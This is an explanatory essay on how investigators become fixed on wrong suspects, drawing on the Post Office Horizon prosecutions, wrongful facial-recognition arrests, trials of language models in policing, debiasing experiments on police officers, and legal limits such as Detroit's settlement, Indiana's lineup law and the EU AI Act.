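In May 2020, Michael Williams gave a lift to a young man from his neighbourhood, Safarian Herring, and drove him to hospital after somebody shot him. Williams said the shot came from another car. Police arrested him that August. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that the key evidence was a loud bang picked up by ShotSpotter, a network of microphones, and silent video of a car. Williams spent almost a year in a Chicago jail before prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021 for lack of evidence.

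Williams's name did not come from the microphones. Their report was evidence only that somebody had fired a gun, which Williams had said from the start. It didn't conflict with his story, because a shot from another car would have made a bang in the same place. The report was about equally likely whether Williams or someone in another car fired, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it can't help anyone choose between the two accounts.

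These three publicised cases suggest that a lead is easier to drop when a quick check can settle it. Anyone can check a licence plate by reading it, but no record would have shown who shot Herring. With only three cases, all of them publicised, we can't tell how long false leads usually last.

### Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, counted less than that, the difference appeared as a shortfall. The Post Office made sub-postmasters pay for shortfalls. They couldn't dispute the figure in Horizon and could only phone a helpline.

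Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had known before the rollout that this could happen. From 2000 to the autumn of 2013, the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute people who worked in its branches in England and Wales. Other authorities did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people.

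*Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal judgment that quashed 39 of the convictions, is the fullest official account of these prosecutions so far. Josephine Hamilton, the first person named in it, phoned the Horizon help desk 26 times between October 2003 and June 2006. She also phoned another Post Office helpline many times. Someone stealing from the Post Office would have little reason to keep asking its help desk about the figures.

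The Post Office's own investigator reported no evidence of theft, but the Post Office still charged her with it. It agreed to drop the theft charge if she pleaded guilty to false accounting, repaid £36,644.89 and did not blame the computer. She pleaded guilty in November 2007 and did not clear her name until April 2021.

The false accounting charge shows how a software error could produce what looked like independent evidence of guilt. A branch couldn't start a new trading period until the sub-postmaster had declared its accounts. Some sub-postmasters who couldn't afford to make up a shortfall declared cash they didn't have. A thief would also enter false figures, so an investigator could easily think they confirmed a theft, although a frightened innocent person had nearly as much reason to enter them.

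### What investigators did not ask for

Fujitsu recorded every keystroke staff made in each branch, which could have shown what caused a disputed shortfall. The Post Office had a contractual right to this data, but only for a limited number of requests each year, and further requests were expensive. When Seema Misra's defence lawyers asked for Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost. In Hamilton's case the data was put on a disc, but nobody examined it for software errors or signs of theft.

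In *Expert Report Volume 2*, Atkinson (2023) reviewed 20 of the Post Office's case files for the inquiry. Investigators consistently failed to follow reasonable lines of inquiry, including the suspect's finances, training and calls to the helplines, and the reliability of the Horizon data. The finances would have been an obvious place to start because they could have shown where any stolen money went. In most of the cases, the lawyers who should have supervised the investigators did not make up for these failures.

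Atkinson also found that the Post Office expected defendants to say exactly what was wrong with Horizon before it would disclose material about faults. Most had no way to know. They could see that the figure was wrong, or at least that they couldn't explain it, but Fujitsu held the records of known errors.

An earlier reviewer, the forensic accountant Ron Warmington, saw the same pattern. He wrote in 2013 that investigators were "overwhelmingly focused" on getting people to admit false accounting and paid little attention when those people mentioned odd transactions, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as ‘enemies’*. No investigator in the cases he examined recorded any suspicion of a wider problem, although unconnected people were making similar claims. Warmington worked from case files and did not interview the investigators, so his findings are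 stronger evidence of what the investigators did than of why they did it.

### Fault reports and past convictions

Sub-postmasters complained about Horizon almost from the start. In one case, recorded in April 2001, Royal Mail engineers visited a branch and saw the phantom transactions that the sub-postmaster had reported. Fujitsu still blamed operator error. Mr Justice Fraser, the High Court judge who examined Horizon in 2019, called that conclusion "simply and entirely unsupportable". He found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 had done lasting damage.

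Post Office lawyers wrote of defendants and their solicitors jumping on a "Horizon bandwagon". The suspicion had some basis, since a thief would also have reason to blame the computer, and any defendant could have copied the excuse after Computer Weekly reported on Horizon's problems in 2009. But copying can't explain the complaints made from 2000 until then, or what the engineers saw.

The Post Office also treated its convictions as evidence that Horizon worked. In January 2012 its board asked whether the criticism in the press had any substance. The board was assured, among other things, that the Post Office had won every criminal prosecution in which it had used evidence based on Horizon's integrity.

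How much each conviction should have reassured the board depended on how likely a trial was to expose faulty software. Suppose prosecutions succeed 95% of the time if the software is sound. A director who thinks a trial would expose faulty software half the time should multiply the odds that it is sound by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, after each conviction. Ten convictions would multiply them by about 600.

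That assumption was badly wrong, because many defendants pleaded guilty and the courts did not see the fault records. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that only about 7.5% of those prosecuted were acquitted. If prosecutions based on faulty software succeed 92.5% of the time, ten convictions multiply the odds that the software is sound by only 1.3. The Court of Appeal observed that each successful prosecution appeared to be further evidence that Horizon was reliable, and that the Post Office then cited its record against the next person who questioned it.

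A police force could make the same mistake with face matches by counting guilty pleas as proof that its software works, without knowing how often innocent people would also plead guilty.

### Trust in the machine, or protection of the Post Office

For more than a decade, the Post Office believed a computer's figures over people it had chosen for a position of trust. It was also the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and admitting a fault in one case would have put the others in doubt. This may partly explain why it appeared to defer to the computer far more than people did in experiments on machine authority. A police force, by contrast, can usually admit one false match without reopening its earlier cases.

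Both motives appear in a report that a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote in August 2010. Ismay described Horizon as robust and discussed an independent review as a way to give other people "the same confidence that we have". He also warned that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its systems, all its prosecutions would have to stop. The Post Office did not commission an independent review until 2012.

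Other documents are harder to explain by simple trust in the software. A 2010 note about a bug affecting about 40 branches listed, as a possible effect, giving branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu employee had vouched for Horizon in witness statements without mentioning two bugs he knew about. A few weeks later, Clarke wrote that he had heard of an instruction to destroy minutes of a call about Horizon's faults.

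Still, the people who kept quiet about faults were not necessarily the ones who interviewed sub-postmasters. If that secrecy kept fault reports from investigators, they had some reason to believe in good faith that Horizon was sound. However, according to Computer Weekly, Jeremy Folkes, a former senior technical lead at the Post Office, told the inquiry that investigation teams knew of concerns about the system but ignored them. The magazine adds that investigators were convinced that sub-postmasters were falsifying their accounts. That belief would have made a shortfall look like theft even if a clerk had worked out the figures by hand.

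Escalation may have added to this, since each conviction made a fault harder to admit. The Post Office stopped using Horizon data to prosecute people in 2013 but kept defending the software in the High Court until 2019. By then it faced claims from more than 500 people. This looks more like an organisation protecting itself than investigators trusting the software's output.

The Court of Appeal made no finding on whether any individual believed that Horizon was reliable. The inquiry will cover who knew what in later volumes, but its chair wrote in July 2026 that the report was still some months from being ready (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Horizon is strong evidence that an organisation can treat a machine's output as beyond question for years, but until the report is published, the case does little to show that the organisation did so because the output came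 from a machine.

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This gave Horizon some authority regardless of what anyone thought of computers, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence that could have rebutted the presumption in these cases. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, has called for a review of the presumption, and the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the subject in 2025.

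### Language models in police work

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can influence an investigation without naming anyone. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give language models within five years. Many are already in trials or at the proof-of-concept stage. The tasks include summarising reports, suggesting questions for witnesses, drafting witness statements, finding passages where witnesses corroborate one another, listing what police still have to prove, and writing the case summary that prosecutors read before they decide on a charge.

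Those last two could easily encourage tunnel vision. The list isn't exhaustive, but it includes no equivalent tool for finding contradictions between witnesses or evidence that would clear the suspect. A detective who receives a page of corroboration is seeing the results of a one-sided search that they didn't choose to make. The danger lies in what police ask the technology to do, since it could also look for contradictions.

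Errors in the text are another risk. In a trial by Hertfordshire police, a program that drafted witness statements added that a woman was of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. An invented description like this could wrongly incriminate or clear a suspect. Calder and colleagues also warn about omissions. These may be harder to catch, because an officer who reads only a summary cannot tell that it left out an alibi.

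The best-known British failure involved football supporters rather than a suspect. West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot while gathering information about supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, before a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Copilot's output included a past match against West Ham that never took place, and the force cited it in arguing that the supporters should be kept away. According to *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026), senior officers repeated the claim in safety meetings and to members of parliament. The chief constable later said the force had thought the information came from a Google search. If so, special trust in a language model can't explain why senior officers kept believing it.

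No published study appears to have measured whether a language model's summary or suggestions change which suspects investigators consider, or how readily they give one up. Calder and colleagues found little research on these tools in policing. The main exception was an evaluation of the Hertfordshire trial, which drew on interviews with users and others involved about the quality of the statements and the effect on productivity. Karanasios describes a study, unpublished as of March 2026, which suggests that English police officers using AI need to trust and mistrust its recommendations at the same time.

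## What makes investigators reconsider

Police forces can try to change how an officer thinks about a suspect, or they can forbid the next step until there is more evidence. Psychologists have tested ways to change officers' thinking in experiments, with mixed results. Legislatures and courts have mostly required more evidence instead, and hardly anyone has measured the effect.

### Arguing against one's own suspect

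The most encouraging result comes from a study in which Barbara O'Brien had people review a murder file. Lenz and colleagues report that participants who had to look for reasons against their first theory became less biased, while those who only had to come up with other theories did not.

A likely reason is that a reader can write down two more names without rethinking the evidence, but to argue that Bill Briggs is innocent, she has to ask what else could explain the shop assistant's hesitant identification. A detective with a face match could do the same by writing down how an innocent person might have reached the top of the list, for instance because the offender has no picture in the gallery. The exercise takes a few minutes and mainly affects how people weigh evidence, but it can also prompt a search, because a possibility such as "he may have been at work" can be checked.

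Later attempts have been less successful. In 2018 Eric Rassin tested an informal, pen-and-paper version of a likelihood ratio, in which people rate how well each piece of evidence fits the suspect's guilt and how well it fits another explanation. He found that it reduced bias. In 2024 Niccolson and Rassin had police officers consider alternative scenarios and found no similar benefit. Their study used confession evidence, which may be unusually hard to discount, but officers need such a tool most when the evidence of guilt looks strong.

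Enide Maegherman and colleagues asked people to justify, explain or try to refute their verdict in a murder case. All three groups thought the defendant about equally guilty, although those who had to explain or refute their verdict took more account of the exonerating evidence.

Some of the failures provide little evidence about whether the remedies work, because the participants had no bias to remove.

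### The Dutch outside critic

After the Schiedam conviction collapsed, an official inquiry led the Dutch police to introduce *tegenspraak*, or contradiction. A detective from outside the team reviews a complex investigation and asks whether the evidence supports the team's theories, whether the team has followed other lines of inquiry, and whether it dropped other theories for good reasons.

The critic can affect every stage of an investigation, from the search for evidence to the decision to continue. Lenz and colleagues report evidence that critics make teams reflect more, but the effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open the team's leader is to criticism. Critics may therefore help less when the leader has tunnel vision, since such a leader is probably less open to criticism than most.

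Critics can also absorb the team's view. In 2007, José Kerstholt and Annemarie Eikelboom asked professional crime analysts to take a fresh look at a realistic investigation. Analysts who knew the team's working theory leaned towards it, and about seven years' experience made them no less likely to do so than about seven months'. A critic should therefore read the file before hearing whom the team suspects.

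When the lead is a face match, a police force could go further and remove the match, and any evidence that rests on the suspect's looks, from the critic's file. The critic would then say what evidence still points to the suspect. In the Shinola case, there would have been none. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

The practice takes up an experienced detective's time, so forces are likely to reserve it for major cases. Few of the known false matches would count as major cases, since many involved thefts or bad cheques. Handing a suspect to a different officer after the arrest takes less time, but the Swedish officers asked hostile questions no matter who had made the decision.

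### A test on German police

Dutch police also have a method called scenario reconstruction. Investigators first work out what could have happened, treating everyone involved as a person of interest, and only then ask who did it. They look for evidence that would rule out each scenario. A face search reverses this order by naming a person before investigators have established what happened. When police arrested Jason Vernau, for example, they had correctly identified the man in the picture but were wrong about what he was doing at the bank.

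Lenz and colleagues tested the method's two main ideas on 293 current and future German police officers in early 2025. Participants were 25 years old on average, with about three years' practical experience, and most were in training. They read the Schiedam case with the suspect's name changed. The suspect looked guilty because he had confessed and, weeks earlier, had offered a boy money for sex in the same park.

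The researchers randomly divided the officers in two ways, making four groups. Half the officers named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against them, while the other half described two ways the crime could have happened. All the officers then received new evidence about timing. The attack took place between 17:15 and 17:34. The suspect had clocked out of a job eleven minutes away and could not have reached the park before 17:27, so he had at most seven minutes to find the children, lead them into the bushes, attack them and get away.

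Next, half of each group listed how the new evidence supported their first answer, and the rest listed how it contradicted that answer. Finally, they all proposed three next steps for the investigation and rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that the man was guilty.

| First task | Average guilt rating after listing support | Average guilt rating after listing contradictions |
|---|---|---|
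| Name a suspect | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Describe two scenarios | 44.3 | 44.7 |

Neither instruction lowered the ratings. The researchers' estimates make it unlikely that either of them reduced the average by more than about four points.

In a pilot, 36 other people rated the man's guilt before seeing the times, and their average was 51. If the officers would have given a similar rating at that point, evidence that made his guilt highly improbable lowered their rating by only about seven points. This comparison is loose because the pilot participants came from an online panel.

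Officers who had worked in a criminal investigation department, the branch that handles serious crime, rated the innocent man about nine points higher than other officers did, but years of police experience made no difference. Officers from these departments may have learned to trust confessions because most of those they see are probably true. The researchers did not assign officers to departments, so the difference may have another cause.

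The study has a serious weakness as a test of debiasing, because many officers may not have been biased against the man the case file was meant to make them suspect. Of the 159 officers whose first answer clearly named a suspect, more chose the boy who had survived the attack than chose this man.

### Better next steps with the same ratings

The instructions did seem to change what officers wanted to do next. Those who had described scenarios proposed more steps for examining the evidence as a whole instead of focusing on one person. Those who had listed contradictions proposed more steps that could disprove an assumption, such as asking the man's colleagues whether he left work straight after clocking out. Officers given either instruction also proposed more of the steps that the other instruction called for, so they were probably doing more than repeating what they had just read.

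It may seem odd to plan better inquiries without becoming less sure of guilt, but planning a check is no reason to change one's mind. In the earlier example, a suspect has a 40% chance of being guilty, and asking for his work record will move that to either 3% or 62%. There is a 37% chance that he has a record and a 63% chance that he hasn't, so the average of the two results is

*0.37 × 3% + 0.63 × 62% ≈ 40%*

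A perfectly rational detective who has decided to ask will still say 40% until the answer comes. The gain comes later, when the employer sends the timesheet. The German officers never got that far, because the researchers did not tell them what their proposed steps would have turned up. (This can't excuse their reaction to the seven minutes, which they already knew about.)

The finding is fragile, however, because the scorers often disagreed. One person scored all the proposed steps, and a second scored a fifth of them as a check. They gave the same score only 51% of the time on whether a step focused on a suspect or on the evidence, and 56% of the time on whether it sought confirmation. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.34 and 0.36. Still, neither scorer knew which instructions an officer had received, and random disagreement usually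 hides a real difference rather than creating a false one.

When Lenz and colleagues left out the 56 officers who had not followed the instructions properly, the effects should have become stronger, but most shrank and were no longer clear. This result is harder to dismiss than the first. A smaller sample gives less precise results, but this is still a reason to wait for a replication before training a police force this way.

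All these experiments started with a suspect from an ordinary case file. None appears to have tested whether the same exercises make officers less committed to a suspect named by software.

### Why "lead only" has not been enough

The "lead only" rule is meant to interrupt commitment to a suspect by requiring police to find other evidence before they act. It did not protect Robert Williams, and the Washington Post found that departments often broke their own versions of it.

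Warnings fall short partly because they describe how an officer should regard a name but not what he should do. In a 2022 review cited by Lenz and colleagues, Tess Neal and colleagues concluded that warning people about bias is not enough to reduce it. The rule also doesn't define "other evidence", so an officer who has compared the two pictures himself, or has a witness's pick from a lineup, can honestly believe he has complied.

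Enforcement is also weak. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a violation "can only form the basis for internal discipline and/or criminal charges". Prosecutors are unlikely to charge an officer over a hasty arrest, so in practice discipline would be left to the department, whose own supervisors may have approved the arrest.

The rule may still prevent a good many wrongful arrests, since the matches that police drop early rarely become public.

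Vendors favour this kind of rule. Clearview AI tells its customers that search results are leads that officers must verify, so it can blame the police for a wrongful arrest. The warning costs the company almost nothing. A similarity threshold that made the software return no match for a poor image would act earlier, before investigators had a name to become attached to. But it would also miss some offenders, which would make the product look worse to buyers.

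### The Detroit settlement

Detroit accepted much stricter terms when it settled with Williams in June 2024. Its police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a lineup pick. They may only put a matched person in a lineup if independent and reliable evidence also links that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

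These terms close the gap in the older rule. The ban on lineups protects corroboration by stopping police from using a look-alike's face as evidence twice. The ban on arrests keeps officers from committing to a suspect too early. Porcha Woodruff's arrest in 2023 rested mainly on an algorithm's match and a witness's lineup pick, so the terms should have prevented it.

Detroit also promised to audit cases since 2017 in which its police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. An audit can find people who pleaded guilty or never learned about the search, while other remedies depend on somebody noticing a mistake.

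The limits in Detroit's agreement take up detectives' time and cause some delay in cases where the match was right. Detroit accepted this, so a big-city force can probably work under such limits. But the agreement binds only Detroit, and nobody appears to have published figures on whether officers there now drop false leads sooner.

### Indiana's lineup law

Indiana has put a similar limit on lineups into state law. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), police who used facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless other evidence supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), though Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.

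Argueta and colleagues think that a law like this might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. That seems right for Robert Williams, Christopher Gatlin and Robert Dillon, since in the published accounts only their faces linked them to the crimes before the lineups. Lineups do not seem to have played any part in the cases of Angela Lipps and Nijeer Parks, so only a limit on arrests could have protected them.

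The wording also doesn't say that the "other evidence" it requires must be independent of the suspect's appearance. A detective could argue that this includes his own comparison of the pictures or the opinion of a colleague who has seen the video. Detroit's terms are better on this point.

The legislature seems to have softened the penalty too. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services, the February 2025 version of the bill let a court exclude an identification if police had broken the rules. Under the Indiana Code (2026), the defence can use a breach to support a claim that the witness was mistaken. A jury might then hear both the identification and the reason to doubt it. Police can also use another procedure approved by the state's law enforcement training board when the statutory one is impossible or impracticable.

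Sanford (2025), in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*, reports that the law also requires police to tell witnesses that the suspect may not be in the lineup and that the investigation will go on whatever they answer. Police must also choose fillers who fit the witness's description and record how confident the witness is. But the law does not require a double-blind lineup, in which neither the witness nor the officer in charge knows who the suspect is. Such a rule would have mattered in Gatlin's case, where the detective steered the victim towards Gatlin's photo, which he could do only because he knew which one it was.

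A less obvious drawback of banning early lineups is that lineups can also clear people. LaDonna Wilson's rejection of Alonzo Sawyer was among the best evidence in his favour. With the earlier illustrative figures, a witness who picks nobody or a filler lowers the probability that a face-search suspect is guilty from 40% to 28%. But police tend to give picks far more weight than rejections, so the ban probably protects more innocent people than it harms.

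### The ruling in Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit

Lawsuits put pressure on police after a wrongful arrest. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque, and he is suing Detective Ryan Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. The Post found four arrests in Florence that were made without independent evidence.

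In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech, he also ruled that Kilmer does not have qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke a legal rule that was already clearly established. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had argued that Vizcay Osorio had not shown such a breach.

At this point in a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Meredith decided that an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI match would be a legal wrong. He did not decide whether Kilmer relied on the match alone, and Kilmer can still dispute that claim. No one has won damages. Other judges may find his reasoning persuasive, but a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

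Meredith also wrote that there was "good reason" to think a judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Vizcay Osorio. This point could change police practice more than the principle about AI. An officer who must describe the search has to put its weaknesses in writing, and judges will sometimes refuse the warrant as a result.

The Kentucky ruling concerns a match with no other evidence. In Woodruff's case, police had both a match and a lineup pick, and the judge sided with the officer. If other courts follow both decisions, police will have a strong reason to get a lineup pick after every match.

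Besides a finding about his own arrest, Dillon's lawsuit against Jacksonville Beach and the sheriff of Jacksonville seeks a permanent injunction, according to the ACLU. This court order could control what police do in later cases, as the Detroit settlement does.

### Other rules in America, Britain and Europe

Several American states limit what police can do with a match. In Washington State, a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland adopted a similar rule in 2024, two years after Sawyer's arrest there. Maryland also requires independently obtained evidence and restricts searches to a list of more serious crimes. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

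The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators in England and Wales to follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. This duty applies however police got the name, and it is relevant to the many known failures in which nobody checked an alibi. But a busy officer has wide discretion over which lines of inquiry are "reasonable", and the duty did not prevent police from detaining Alvi Choudhury. To make an arrest in England, police also need only reasonable suspicion that the person committed the crime and a reason why the arrest is necessary. A resemblance can fairly easily be enough for reasonable suspicion.

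Britain had no statute specifically about police facial recognition when the government opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bars police from making a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on a biometric search of recorded images. It also requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, though countries can exempt police where they consider this requirement disproportionate. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly until December 2027.

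A second reviewer adds less evidence than the first, because the same look-alikes tend to fool both. If their mistakes were unrelated and each had the volunteers' likelihood ratio of 3.2, their joint approval would raise a 40% probability of guilt to 87%. The true figure would be lower, and neither reviewer would have checked where the suspect was. The ban on relying "solely" on the output has the same problem as the American rules, because a police force can say, as Thames Valley Police did, that its officers looked at the pictures and made up their own minds.

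### Do limits on matches lose true leads?

The main argument against these limits is that they let guilty people go, and a Cleveland murder case shows why prosecutors worry about this. After a killing in February 2024, police sent video from a shop to a state intelligence group, which ran it through Clearview AI. Clearview returned several people, and police focused on one of them. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police did not tell the judge who approved a search of his home that they had relied on facial recognition.

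A trial judge excluded the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed. According to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*, prosecutors say that police found the gun used in the killing, that the match was only one part of a larger investigation, and that the jury should hear about the gun. If they are right about the gun, excluding it could prevent a murder conviction.

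This is a real loss, but it came from concealing the search. Police were allowed to use Clearview, and if ordinary detective work had confirmed the lead, as prosecutors say, the officers could have included all of it in the warrant application. Under a disclosure rule, police lose a true lead only if the honest account is too weak to justify a warrant or if they break the rule.

Banning police from holding lineups or making arrests without independent evidence will lose some true leads even when everyone obeys the ban. The number lost depends on how often the top candidate is guilty. Suppose police can find independent evidence against 70% of guilty candidates and 10% of innocent ones. As before, witnesses pick 60% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent look-alikes, and police arrest everyone a witness picks.

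| Per 100 top candidates | Guilty people arrested | Innocent people arrested |
|---|---|---|
| 40 guilty, no limit | 24 | 18 |
| 40 guilty, independent evidence required | 17 | 2 |
| 90 guilty, no limit | 54 | 3 |
| 90 guilty, independent evidence required | 38 | fewer than 1 |

If 40 of the 100 are guilty, the limit prevents 16 wrongful arrests and loses 7 correct ones, which most people would accept. If 90 are guilty, it loses about six correct arrests for every wrongful one it prevents. Some people would accept that too, at least for a shoplifting case, but it is much harder to defend when the offender may kill again. Police who say their matches are nearly always right are therefore making a relevant argument, but to support it they would have to count how often the matches turn out to be wrong.

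The table makes the limits look somewhat worse than they are. Police can keep investigating someone they can't yet arrest, so some of the arrests shown as lost would only be delayed. Requiring the evidence might also lead detectives to look for it and find it more often.

Limits on arrests do the most harm when a stranger commits a crime on camera and leaves nothing else behind, because police may never find the independent evidence the rule requires and the case could go unsolved. But without the rule, police would be arresting people based on a match and a lineup in which the witness may have picked a look-alike. On the figures used here, more than four in ten of those arrested would be innocent.
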